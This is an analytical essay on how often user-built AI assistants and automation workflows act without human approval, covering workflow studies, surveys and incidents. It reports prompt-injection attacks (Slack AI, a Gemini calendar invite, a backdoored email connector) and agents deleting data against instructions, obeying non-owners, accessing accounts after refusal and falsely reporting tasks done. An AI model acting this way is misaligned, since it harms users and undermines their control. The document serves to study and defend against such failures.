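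The result also depends on whether a study counts assistants or tool calls. Suppose ten florists each have an assistant that makes 99 lookups and sends one email a day, and two of the florists have turned off approval for sending. Then 20% of the assistants have standing authority over email, but only 0.2% of the day's tool calls are unapproved emails. A company that wanted to reassure people would probably publish the lower figure, though both are correct.

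### What 6,003 public workflows allow

For automation platforms, Tang and colleagues come closest to such a count. They gathered public n8n templates, kept those with a language model and at least two working steps, and removed duplicates. Much of what remained resembles the work of a small business. In 31% of the workflows, the model mainly writes text, such as emails, reports or marketing posts, and in 18% it mainly extracts information from documents and messages.

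The researchers' program marked the steps in each workflow that run a model, act on an outside service, apply logic, or wait for a person. It then followed the connections forward from every model step to check whether the model's output could reach an outside action, and which steps came in between.

| Route from the model's output to an outside action | Workflows | Share of all 6,003 | Share of the 4,268 with a route |
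|---|---|---|---|
| Through workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.80% | 58.8% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% | 37.3% |
| Through a human gate | 167 | 2.78% | 3.9% |
| No route found | 1,363 | 22.71% | |
| Unresolved | 372 | 6.20% | |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the more useful figure for human gates because it leaves out workflows that never act on anything and so don't need a gate. Of the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output could reach an outside action, 167 had a gate, or about one in 26.

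"Workflow logic" includes steps that act as safeguards, such as checking whether an invoice is a duplicate, and steps that only reformat the model's answer. Neither kind involves a person, so the first two rows should be counted together for standing authority. They add up to 4,101 workflows, or 68.3% of the total.

However, a template has no standing authority until someone imports it and connects an account. The file doesn't show how many people have done so, or whether they added an approval step first.

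### How the labelling rules affect the result

The program gave each workflow one label, and a human gate took priority over everything else, so it labelled a workflow with one route through a reviewer and five without as "human-gated". In one of the researchers' case studies, for example, a workflow takes invoices uploaded to Slack, has Claude extract the amounts, and compares them with a Notion database. It asks a person to decide ambiguous cases, but clear ones apparently go through without review. Logic routes likewise took priority over direct routes, so the number of workflows with at least one direct route is probably higher than 1,592.

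Other rules may have caused the program to miss some gates. It looked for dedicated approval steps or explicit phrases such as "wait for approval". It didn't count words like "review" or "confirm" as evidence of a gate, because they often describe the content of a task. It might have missed a gate that was built from ordinary messaging steps and had an unusual name.

The definition of an action is also broad. It covers any step that may interact with an outside service, so saving a Gmail draft may count the same as sending an email, and a Slack message that only the owner reads may count too. Tang and colleagues write that a saved draft preserves human control, but their marking rules contain no exception for drafts.

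Some real actions may be missing. The program stopped following a route after six steps, so a workflow that sends an email at its eighth step could appear under "No route found". A bigger worry is that the search may have missed emails that agents send through attached tools, because it apparently followed only the lines that set the order of steps. The researchers counted 3,435 links between agents and tools, so this could affect many workflows, and the model has the most freedom in these.

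The errors run in both directions, but they would have to be very large for human gates to be common. If 20% of the workflows that can act had gates, that would be about 854 workflows, and the program would have missed four out of five of them. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and reported that the program had read their structure correctly. If those 200 were typical, a miss rate that high would have left more than twenty missed gates among them, which would have been hard to overlook.

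### What happens when a step fails

Besides using a gate to stop a bad run, users can set a workflow to stop or alert someone when something goes wrong. Tang and colleagues found some form of error handling in 1,829 of the 6,003 workflows (30%), but could connect it to the model's output in only 684 (11% of all workflows).

Most error handling keeps the workflow going. Of 5,383 steps with error handling, 2,608 were set to continue after an error or send it down another path, 1,854 to try again, and 1,575 to pass something on even when the normal output was missing. Some steps had more than one of these settings. Only 111 stopped the workflow with an error, and 100 started a separate workflow to handle failures.

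Retrying makes sense when a website is briefly unavailable, but it doesn't fix an email that quotes the wrong price, because n8n counts the step that wrote it as successful. So in most of these designs, neither a person nor an error setting would catch a plausible mistake before it reached a customer.

### Tools for acting have become popular among developers

Stein's census of MCP tools covers a different population, 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something made up 36% of those available, but their share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Among tools from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an assistant operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

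"Use" here means downloads, and download counts were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with nine tools for reading and one for sending email added to the totals for both kinds of tool, even if nobody used it to send email. Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 5% of server downloads.

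The florist isn't in these figures because she connected Gmail by clicking a button, which downloads nothing. Stein says explicitly that connectors added to a chatbot this way are not counted. The figures also don't measure whether anyone had to approve an action, since a programmer who approves every step downloads the same server as one who approves none.

The census is therefore better evidence of what non-developers will have than of what they have now. Browser control seems to be spreading from hobbyists to ordinary users, as calendar tools did, since Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. These logins have no scopes to count, which makes the gap in the data more serious.

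### IFTTT as a test of whether templates predict use

People may not run the same kinds of workflow that others publish. IFTTT ("If This Then That"), an older automation service, offers a useful precedent. Each of its rules joins a fixed trigger to a fixed action, with no language model involved. Researchers first analysed the rules people had published there and later looked at the rules people had installed.

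*Security & Privacy Flaws in End-User IoT Programming* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) examined 19,323 distinct published rules. It labelled every trigger and action by who could see it and who could cause it, then flagged rules whose combination of the two created a secrecy or integrity problem. A rule has a secrecy problem if it sends private information to a wider audience, for example by uploading every iPhone photo to a public Flickr page. It has an integrity problem if it lets outsiders set off something that only the user should control, for example by saving every email attachment to their cloud storage. The study flagged half the rules: 17% for secrecy, 23% for integrity and 10% for both.

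Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues recruited 28 active users from home-automation forums for *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020) and collected the 732 applets on their accounts. Some applets had several actions, so the researchers counted 743 rules. The 2017 labels covered only 158 of these and flagged 35%. Once updated for newer devices and services, the labels flagged 57%.

They then looked at what the flagged rules were for. Many only wrote to a spreadsheet or notified the owner, and several that sent an email sent it to the owner. Everyone they asked about a connected file said it wasn't shared with anybody. At most about one in five flagged rules was worth worrying about. Just over 3% of all the rules could cause real harm by leaking information, and 8.6% posed a serious integrity risk.

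Published rules thus matched installed ones fairly well in structure (50% flagged, against 35% or 57%) but were a poor guide to harm. Because a missing approval gate is a structural feature, the n8n templates may well show roughly how often people's workflows act without approval. They are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would regret it.

The comparison is limited because 27 of the 28 participants were men, and many of their rules controlled lights and other household devices. An IFTTT rule also does the same thing every time, whereas a model writes a new email for each customer and can make a different mistake in each one. Outgoing messages were the action in only 5.5% of the installed rules, so the study provides little evidence about shops that answer enquiries automatically. The manual review also found that many rules monitored family members, friends or neighbours who might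 not know about it, a problem the labels had missed.

Still, the n8n figures can be corrected using the study's results. In the study, 49.5% of the installed rules only logged something or notified the owner. If about half of the 4,101 n8n workflows without a gate also did only that, the other 2,050 or so, 34% of all 6,003 workflows, would do something more consequential. Even if all 167 gates protected consequential actions, only 7.5% of the workflows that take such actions would have a gate. This correction probably excludes too many workflows, since adding a row to the florist's order sheet would count as logging, even though she delivers flowers according to that sheet.

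### What OpenClaw users write about

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Reddit to study why people give an assistant more freedom, which templates and downloads don't show. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments that mentioned the open-source agent OpenClaw between the end of January and late April 2026. With the help of a language model, they narrowed these to 73,093 first-person accounts and labelled what mattered to the writer in each.

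Writers who valued the agent's independence tended to give it more access. One, who had no coding knowledge, wanted it to open programs and search the web by itself. Another was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital". People who worried about access mostly dealt with it when they installed the agent, for instance by running the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their own files.

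Approval gates caused more friction. One user had a standing rule that "nothing sends without a human" and seemed content with it, because it left only one decision to make. Another complained about repeated permission prompts on a Mac Mini for things they had already asked the agent to do, and concluded that the setup must be wrong. A third ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. In about 70% of posts that were mainly about the effort of supervising the agent, the writer's needs were unmet.

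This fits the earlier finding that people want to be asked about some actions and tire of being asked about others, but it doesn't show how often assistants hold standing authority. The ratios in the study imply that fewer than 3% of the posts were mainly about approvals and other points where a user steps in. But people write about what annoys or excites them, and someone who switched off every approval prompt on the first day may never mention it. The posts also come from early adopters. One user could have written dozens of them, and Ma and colleagues warn that their percentages describe posts, not users.

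### What Anthropic observed

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy is the most direct evidence about behaviour because Anthropic can observe activity on its own systems, but most of the study concerns developers. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people who had used the coding agent Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

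At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes users gradually coming to trust the product but adds that some of the change may simply be users adjusting it to their taste. Either way, these users had chosen to remove the approval requirement. The figures predate 14 August 2026, when automated review became the default for new sessions on most plans, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

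Claude and ChatGPT now take some actions without the user's approval by default. A florist who uses either one has to opt in to approving those actions, whereas developers in early 2026 had to opt out. Because people often leave defaults alone, the developers' 20% to 40% seems likely, if anything, to understate how many ordinary users now have an assistant that can make at least minor changes unasked.

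The other part of the study covers programs that call Anthropic's models through its public API. According to jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI, 80% of tool calls had some safeguard, 73% had a person involved somewhere, and 0.8% took an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. About half of the activity was software engineering.

That leaves 27% of calls with no person involved. The summary doesn't show how many of these calls were irreversible, which is the most important figure here. If 0.8% of its calls were irreversible, an assistant that makes 125 calls a day, most of them lookups, would take about one irreversible action a day.

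### How many people this could concern

Adoption figures don't show what share of user-built assistants hold standing authority, but they do show how fast the number of users is growing. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on 8 September 2026, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) promised that it would help people "proactively". By 1 October, the app had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). According to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. Apparently up to a quarter of its weekly users typed nothing to it that week. They may only have read its suggestions, but approval settings matter most for assistants that people use without prompting.

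The public information about dots is about their availability. OpenAI offers them to individual subscribers and has switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenClaw's popularity is usually given in stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that it had more than 360,000 stars by May 2026. They also note that the agent needs the user's account credentials to do its work and can start on a schedule. However, starring a project takes one click, and many people who starred OpenClaw have probably never installed it.

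Surveys could fill the gap, but the ones at hand measure other things. *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026) presents a survey that Zapier commissioned of 513 American managers. Among those whose organisations use agents, 30% said the agents complete more than 60% of their tasks without human intervention. The figure was 77% where most agents were part of a larger automated workflow and 8% elsewhere. Zapier sells such workflows. The respondents all work for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and a manager's estimate of what agents do in other departments isn't very reliable. An agent that only summarises documents would also count as completing its tasks without intervention, although it has no authority to change anything.

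Independent user surveys have a different weakness. Stein observes that they often don't separate people who chat with a model from people who use an agent. He also cites a survey of 306 people who build or run agents professionally, in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. That is more caution than the n8n templates suggest. But an agent can read an inbox and send several emails within ten steps, so a step limit doesn't ensure that a person approves each email before it is sent.

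### A range, and the missing count

A reasonable estimate is that between a third and two thirds of public n8n workflows containing a language model are designed to take an outside action without human approval. The upper figure, 68%, assumes the published labels are correct. The lower figure, 34%, assumes that half of those workflows only keep records or notify their owner. Agents that act through attached tools could raise the true share above this range. Human approval steps are rare under any plausible assumption, appearing in between 4% and 8% of the workflows that act.

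No such range can be estimated for people who connect accounts to ChatGPT, Claude or Muse. If authority to make any kind of change counts, most people who keep the default settings and have connected an app that can make changes have probably granted some standing authority. If only emails to other people, payments and deletions count, the share could be much smaller, since payments usually need a person's approval and emails may too. Users and outside researchers can't tell from the documentation how often ChatGPT shows an approval card before it sends an email.

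The missing figures are the share of ordinary users' connected assistants that can send messages, make payments or delete data without a person's approval, and how often they do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta presumably have most of the data needed to calculate these figures for their own products, since an assistant has to check its user's settings before it acts.

Outsiders could also use Cobb and colleagues' method to partly measure how often assistants hold standing authority. Their participants installed a browser extension that copied their IFTTT rules and then removed itself, and they answered a questionnaire about what the rules were for. The median participant finished in 18 minutes. A similar study of assistants would have to collect approval settings as well as connections, and it would be just as hard to recruit for. Of the 67 people who started the IFTTT study, 26 dropped out,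 mostly because they didn't want to install the extension. People that careful about access probably also have stricter settings than most, so a study without them would tend to overstate how much authority the average user has granted.

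## How user-built assistants go wrong

Public templates show how often an assistant could act without asking, but they don't record what it did. Evidence of failures comes from people who described their own mishaps, researchers who staged attacks, and a couple of larger tests. In most of these cases, the assistant had permission for every step it took.

### A bank balance in the company Slack

xAI's Grok Bot is a set of always-on agents that sign in to a user's accounts and, according to xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), "only come back when something needs your approval". On 26 September 2026 the product gained a link to bank, card and investment accounts, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) described as direct competition for budgeting apps. The following Thursday, an agent belonging to Shane Mac, a technology founder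 and investor, posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack, under his name.

*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduces parts of the message and the argument that followed. The agent had posted a "monthly financial audit" to a channel for the company's executives. It itemised Mac's spending on a home gym in a barn, down to the drains for a septic tank. When Mac protested, the agent replied "That's on me" and said it would delete the message if it was still up. Nothing in the product stopped the leak, and by the time Mac noticed it, his colleagues could have read it.

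The audit seems to have been routine work sent to the wrong place. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. A blogger called VelvetShark describes the same arrangement as a convenience. He entered the credentials for a marketing-data service once, and Grok Bot stored them so that they were "available to every bot". Users may not realize that a bookkeeping bot and a messaging bot set up this way can use the same credentials.

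Mac's agent also had standing permission to post. Either Grok Bot didn't require approval for Slack messages, or an earlier approval covered this one. Permission to post in Slack usually doesn't specify a channel, but in this case the outcome depended on the channel.

Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* describes how a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on the company forum without approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and briefly exposed sensitive data.

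### How often assistants pick the wrong audience

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues measured this kind of mistake in a simulation for *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026). They work for Wajo AI, which makes a personal assistant called Fo. They simulated shops, clinics, landlords and friends, with working websites and inboxes, and gave each assistant errands to run. A simulated user answered the assistant's questions.

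Some errands tested whether the assistant would send a message or share a private detail without the user's approval. In some, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved, and the assistant should check with the user before emailing Dana. In others, the user has mentioned something in private, such as a relative's diagnosis, and the assistant has to write to a thread that other people read. Each of these errands had a matched control in which the user did want the message sent or the detail shared, so an assistant couldn't score well by refusing everything.

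The researchers compared Fo with three language models that had the same tools and a one-sentence instruction. They also read every violation the automatic graders flagged and decided which were clear harms.

| | Trap runs | Flagged violations | Clear harms | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 175 | 72 | 34 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 174 | 43 | 15 | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 | 48 | 27 | 94% |
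| Fo without its guardrails | 173 | 20 | 5 | 93% |
| Fo | 172 | 10 | 0 | 91% |

The models did something clearly harmful in 9% to 19% of runs. Only about a third to a half of their flagged violations were clear harms. Others were debatable or were errors by the graders or the test software. OpenClaw, which the researchers installed with its default settings, had flagged violations in 26% of runs. The tests were designed to tempt assistants, so these rates should be lower for ordinary errands.

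Wajo was testing its own product and sorted the violations itself, which is a reason to be careful with Fo's zero. The transcripts are more useful. They show that with the guardrails on, the assistant still wrote much the same unrequested emails and still put private details into messages for outsiders. A check then held the unrequested emails until the user had answered, and removed the private details from the messages. On the privacy traps, Fo's instructions and tools alone did no better than the best of the plain models (79% of runs without a violation, against 82%), while adding the guardrails raised this to 91%. But in most of the messages it changed, the check removed something the user had asked to share, such as their own travel dates.

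### "Confirm before acting"

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, set the AI agent OpenClaw to work on her inbox. Futurism reports that she had given it control of her personal computer and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting her email without confirming, and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. According to ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, she had to switch off her Mac to stop it.

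Yue later explained that the agent had lost her instruction when OpenClaw compressed the conversation, which it does when a conversation gets too long for the model to hold. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. According to FAUN.dev, a site for programmers, the agent was left with the goal of cleaning the inbox without the instruction, and Yue called the episode a rookie mistake.

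Her rule existed only as a sentence in a chat. A setting such as "Always ask" is stored outside the conversation, and the product checks it before each call, so compression can't remove it. The florist has no reason to know the difference, since typing "always check with me first" feels as firm as choosing it from a menu. Her own trial run might also mislead her, as Yue's did, because a week of light email won't show what happens in a long session.

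A model can also break a rule it still has access to. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which mainly serves car rental firms, was watching a coding agent when it deleted company data. When asked why, the agent quoted its rule against destructive commands and admitted breaking it, ICAEW reports, so it still had access to the rule's text.

A user's refusal may not stop an assistant either. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (Kahan, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports research in which Grok's agents tried to access users' email and calendars after the users had said no.

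### Instructions from a stranger

A language model receives its user's request and the text of an incoming email as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which to follow. Krebs on Security (2026) describes assistants with access to people's accounts as blurring the line between data and code. To exploit this through prompt injection, an attacker only has to put instructions where the assistant will read them.

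An early case in a workplace product, Slack's AI feature, came to light in August 2024. The feature answered an employee's questions by searching the messages that employee could see, including those in private channels. The security firm PromptArmor showed that somebody could plant text in a public channel to influence the answer to a colleague's question about something private. The answer could include a link disguised as a request to sign in again, and clicking it would send the private information to the attacker's server (Willison, 2024). Slack's first reply to PromptArmor made Willison doubt that the company understood how serious the flaw was. Slack then fixed it, according to OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024).

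Calendars have the same weakness, because anyone who knows a person's email address can send an invitation. In August 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text in an invitation could lead Google's Gemini to operate devices in the target's home after the target asked it about his schedule.

Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, later coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make these attacks so damaging: the assistant can read private data, it is exposed to text from people the user doesn't trust, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because an attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to redirect the model, or no way to get the data out.

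Gmail alone gives the florist's assistant all three. It holds her customers' messages, accepts text from anybody, and can send information out once she has allowed sending. She can't stop strangers writing to her, since that is how she gets orders, and the assistant is little use to her if it can't read her mail, so sending is the part she can restrict. With an assistant that only saves drafts or waits for her approval of each email, nothing leaves through her mail unless she lets it. Other routes are easier to overlook. In the Slack case the route was a link in an answer, and an assistant that can open web pages can pass information along in the addresses it visits.

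Willison's rule concerns data theft. An attacker who wants to cause damage needs fewer conditions, because it is enough for the assistant to read text the attacker planted and have permission to delete data or make payments.

Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that planted text can arrive in pieces that "appear benign in isolation", enter an agent's long-term memory, and only later combine into instructions. Users sometimes create a route for planted text themselves. VelvetShark copied 3,990 files of personal notes to his agents' cloud computer, and when a coding assistant on his Mac writes a note, a Grok Bot picks it up and carries it out. This lets him pass work between products, but anything that can write to the notes can also give the bot instructions.

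### A mail server with an extra recipient

The connectors in these cases all worked as their makers intended, but in September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported a malicious one. The package, called postmark-mcp, let an assistant use Postmark, a service through which businesses send receipts and other routine email. Postmark had not published it. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

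An approval gate wouldn't have helped, because the approval card would have shown the right customer and text, and the server would have added the extra recipient after the user approved the email. A container would have let the copy through as ordinary mail. The developer removed the package from the public registry after the discovery, but that didn't protect people who had already installed it.

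A connector that runs on its maker's own computers can change in this way without users installing anything.

Faults can also arise without bad intent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among OpenClaw's risks both malicious add-ons from its public marketplace and "silent breakage", where an add-on stops behaving as before because its developer tidied up the code. Samuel Colvin, who helps maintain the Model Context Protocol's software, told Olvera that the protocol's designers "could have been more deliberate" about authentication, the check that a request comes from the right account. They added it only after the protocol had begun to spread.

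### Two harmless permissions

Suppose the florist lets her assistant read her Google Drive files, create events in her calendar, and invite guests to them, all without asking for her approval. Google Calendar emails each guest an invitation that includes the event's description.

| What the assistant may do | Read her customer list | Put text in front of an outsider | Leak the list |
|---|---|---|---|
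| Read Drive files | Yes | No | No |
| Create calendar events | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together, the two permissions let the assistant send any file's contents to anyone with an email address, although neither is labeled as permission to send anything. An attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in a supplier's shared price list. The assistant could also expose data without an attack. If the florist asks it to schedule Saturday's deliveries and invite the driver, the model might copy the full customer list into the event description, including phone numbers and notes about who hasn't paid, as information the driver may need.

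When a user connects her Google calendar to an assistant, Google's consent screen describes what the assistant may do in the calendar. To warn her accurately about the risk of combining permissions, the screen would also have to cover what the assistant can read elsewhere. Google might manage this for Drive, which it also runs. But if her files were in Dropbox, Google wouldn't know about that connection, and Dropbox's own screen couldn't mention her calendar. Clearer wording wouldn't solve this, because the danger comes from the two permissions together.

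The number of such routes grows faster than the number of permissions. If an assistant can read private data in four places and reach outsiders in three, data could leave by 4 × 3 = 12 routes, but the user has approved only seven permissions. Approving one more way to reach outsiders adds four routes. OpenAI has the full list of the florist's connections, so it is in a better position to show her the routes than any of the services she connects.

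Jin and colleagues list this risk as "cross-tool composition", with a browser and a file tool as their example. Mac's leak is a real case. It could happen only because his bot had access to his bank account and could also post in Slack.

Users want most routes, though, because they connect several accounts so that the assistant will carry information between them. Warnings about all 12 would only add to the florist's approval fatigue, so a product would have to pick out the few that lead from sensitive information to someone outside.

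### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in six OpenClaw agents they set up in February 2026. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some in good faith and some trying to trick them.

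The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed orders from people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information. Some were vulnerable to a person posing as the owner. Others got into loops that consumed resources, or passed unsafe practices on to each other. One agent that was supposed to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, the agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. These false reports are a particular problem for small businesses, where people may read only the part that says the task is done.

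The failure most relevant to the florist's shop is obeying the wrong person. Everyone who emails her is what Shapira and colleagues call a "non-owner", someone who deals with the agent without authority over it. An assistant that answers her mail gets requests from non-owners all day and is supposed to grant many of them. A bride may move her own delivery, but she may not move someone else's or ask what another customer paid. A new employee would understand this without being told, but the assistant has to rely on the florist's instructions and guess at what they don't cover.

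Some attacks failed. Agents refused to help fake the sender of an email and rejected attempts to manipulate them, and in one case they coordinated with each other over suspicious requests. The researchers wanted examples of successful attacks, and each needed to work only once, so the study doesn't measure how often agents fail.

The set-up also differs from most people's, since few non-specialists would knowingly give an assistant unlimited control of a computer. But Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw installed on a personal machine can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there, so in that respect their isolated agents were safer than an ordinary installation.

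The researchers were also surprised by how little the agents did unprompted. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but these agents rarely used the chance and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, which may partly explain this. Personal agents released since then are marketed on their ability to find work for themselves, so this finding is probably outdated.

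### What a review would have caught

Someone who spent an hour reviewing each of these set-ups beforehand would have listed what the assistant could read, who could add text to what it read, where it could send information, and which actions needed approval.

Mac's leak would have been the easiest to catch. The list would have shown that agents with access to his bank account could also post to his colleagues, and he could have moved the finances to a separate assistant or required approval for Slack messages. A reviewer would also have objected at once to the unlimited commands in *Agents of Chaos*, although removing them wouldn't have taught the agents whom to obey.

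It is less certain that a reviewer would have helped Yue. One who asked where the confirmation rule was stored would have found the weakness. But Yue knew more about AI safety than almost any reviewer an individual could find, and she had tried the agent out first.

Looking up the publisher would have been enough to catch the fake Postmark server. Reading the code before the sixteenth version would not have helped, because a single review can't cover later changes. Customers could hardly have found the Slack flaw, which was inside the product.

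A review would also miss most of the mistakes in Wajo's simulation. Olieslagers and colleagues found that Fo's judgement without its guardrails was "not reliable from run to run", so someone who tested a tempting request twice might see the right answer both times. Requiring the user to approve the message itself is a better defence here, as long as they read it.

Companies have people to do this kind of checking. Joe Sullivan, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that consumers don't. He advises them to "start narrow" and widen access as they come to trust the agent. He had an agent book him a rental car without giving it access to his account with the rental company. Narrow access limits the damage from every failure described here, including those a review would miss, but it is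 hard to maintain because an assistant becomes more useful with each account it can use.

### How serious the recorded cases are

Little of this hurt anyone badly. Slack fixed its flaw after researchers reported it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran in a laboratory, and no message in Wajo's simulation could reach a real person. Yue's agent "nearly" emptied her inbox, according to Futurism, and Mac was mainly embarrassed. The fake Postmark server handled real users' mail, but the other attacks described here were demonstrations. Most of these cases support the view that ordinary users face more danger from an assistant's own mistakes than from hackers.

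Some cases were more serious. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion at PocketOS threw the company into chaos for 30 hours. The agent belonged to a developer and had access that few non-technical owners would grant, but the business was small and its customers depended on it. Meta's Muse gave away a user's home address, and a stranger came to his door. The News International also reports that Muse sent unsolicited emails and tried to sabotage another app its user was building.

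"Reversible" describes deletions better than disclosures. A business can restore a calendar, and often a mailbox, but Mac's executives can't unlearn his bank balance.

Researchers staged many of the cases, which is less reassuring than it sounds. They publish flaws so that somebody will fix them before criminals use them, so we would expect many such findings whether the danger was slight or the researchers were early. The incidents that users report are also unrepresentative. Mac and Yue both had an audience and a failure dramatic enough to post about. If the florist's assistant tells one customer another customer's delivery address, the florist may never find out, and the mistake won't appear in any collection of incidents.

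The record is also short. Mac's leak came five days after Grok Bot began connecting to bank accounts, and Muse had been available for less than three months by early December 2026.

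## Who counts as the designer

Whoever takes the blame when an agent makes a mistake didn't necessarily design the set-up. After Shane Mac's agent posted his bank balances, the agent wrote "That's on me", but it hadn't chosen which accounts it could reach. Summer Yue called it her own rookie mistake when an agent deleted her email, though she hadn't decided how OpenClaw shortens a long conversation.

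A designer, in the ordinary sense, plans how something will work before it exists. By that standard, the florist's assistant may have no designer, since she connected four accounts to solve four small problems. People also use the word more loosely, for whoever determined the features that matter. People who ask who designed an assistant usually have a practical question, such as who should have noticed a fault or who can fix it, and these may be different people. Legal responsibility is a separate question.

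### Four tests

Four tests cover most of what people mean by the question:

1. Choice: who chose the parts and joined them together?
2. Intention: who meant the assistant to behave this way?
3. Foresight: who could have predicted the behaviour?
4. Change: who can alter it now?

The tests must be applied to a specific behaviour, which here is the assistant sending a customer a reply that no person has approved.

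Intention is the hardest to determine, because people who delegate give a goal and leave the steps open. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, notes that a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every sub-goal in advance. It would therefore be too strict to require that the florist intended each email. But wanting enquiries answered does not mean she intended everything the assistant did to answer them, and she plainly did not intend the reply that promised last year's price. The fair test is only whether somebody meant replies to go out without approval.

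The company that provides an assistant and the customer who uses it can foresee different things about its mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 replies sent without approval contains a serious mistake. A florist whose assistant sends ten replies a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for the first one. A company whose customers' assistants send a million replies a day would see about 100 such mistakes daily. The company can foresee that mistakes will happen, but not that an assistant will offer a bride 12 June when the shop already has two weddings that day. The florist knows her diary, so she could foresee that if she knew the assistant wouldn't check it.

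### Three cases

In the first case, the florist has connected Gmail to ChatGPT and left the approval setting unchanged. ChatGPT classes a short note to a customer as low risk and sends it. In the second, she imports an n8n template whose last step already sends replies to enquiries. In the third, she asks ChatGPT for "something to deal with enquiries that come in when I'm closed". ChatGPT writes an n8n workflow, which she imports, connects to Gmail and switches on. ChatGPT chose to make the workflow send replies rather than save drafts, and she never said which she wanted.

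The table lists the tests that each party passes, at least in part.

| | Mail assistant on default settings | Copied template | Workflow the assistant wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Choice (accounts), some foresight, change | Choice (template and accounts), intention, foresight, change | Choice (accounts), some foresight, change |
| Template author | Not involved | Choice (steps and prompts), intention, some foresight | No person did this job |
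| Connector author | Choice (a tool for sending), change for all users | Choice (a tool for sending), change for all users | Choice (a tool for sending), change for all users |
| Automation platform | Not involved | Choice (the range of steps), change for all users | Choice (the range of steps), change for all users |
| Assistant maker | Choice (the default), intention, some foresight, change for all users | Not involved | Choice (how the assistant writes workflows), some foresight |
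| Model developer | Some foresight | Some foresight | Choice (training that shaped the steps), some foresight |

OpenAI is both the assistant maker and the model developer in the first and third cases. The table lists the two roles separately because the assistant maker decides when the product asks for approval, while the model developer trains the model. In the second case, the workflow calls a model directly, without a chat product.

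With the default settings, OpenAI passes the intention test because it intends low-risk actions to run without a person's approval. But the florist is the one who can change what happens in her account right away.

With the copied template, intention and the ability to make changes are even more clearly separated. The template's author meant replies to go out and wrote the prompts that shape them, but can't access the copy in the florist's account. The florist passes all four tests if she read the template's description and looked at its last step, but only two if she did neither.

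In the third case, the best answer to the choice test is the model, which isn't a person or a company. Adding it as a seventh candidate wouldn't help anyone who wants the workflow corrected, since it won't revisit the workflow unless someone prompts it. The connector's author may be just as hard to identify. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. AI may have written a few lines or nearly the whole program, so the figure doesn't show how many connectors have virtually no human author.

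### The user as designer

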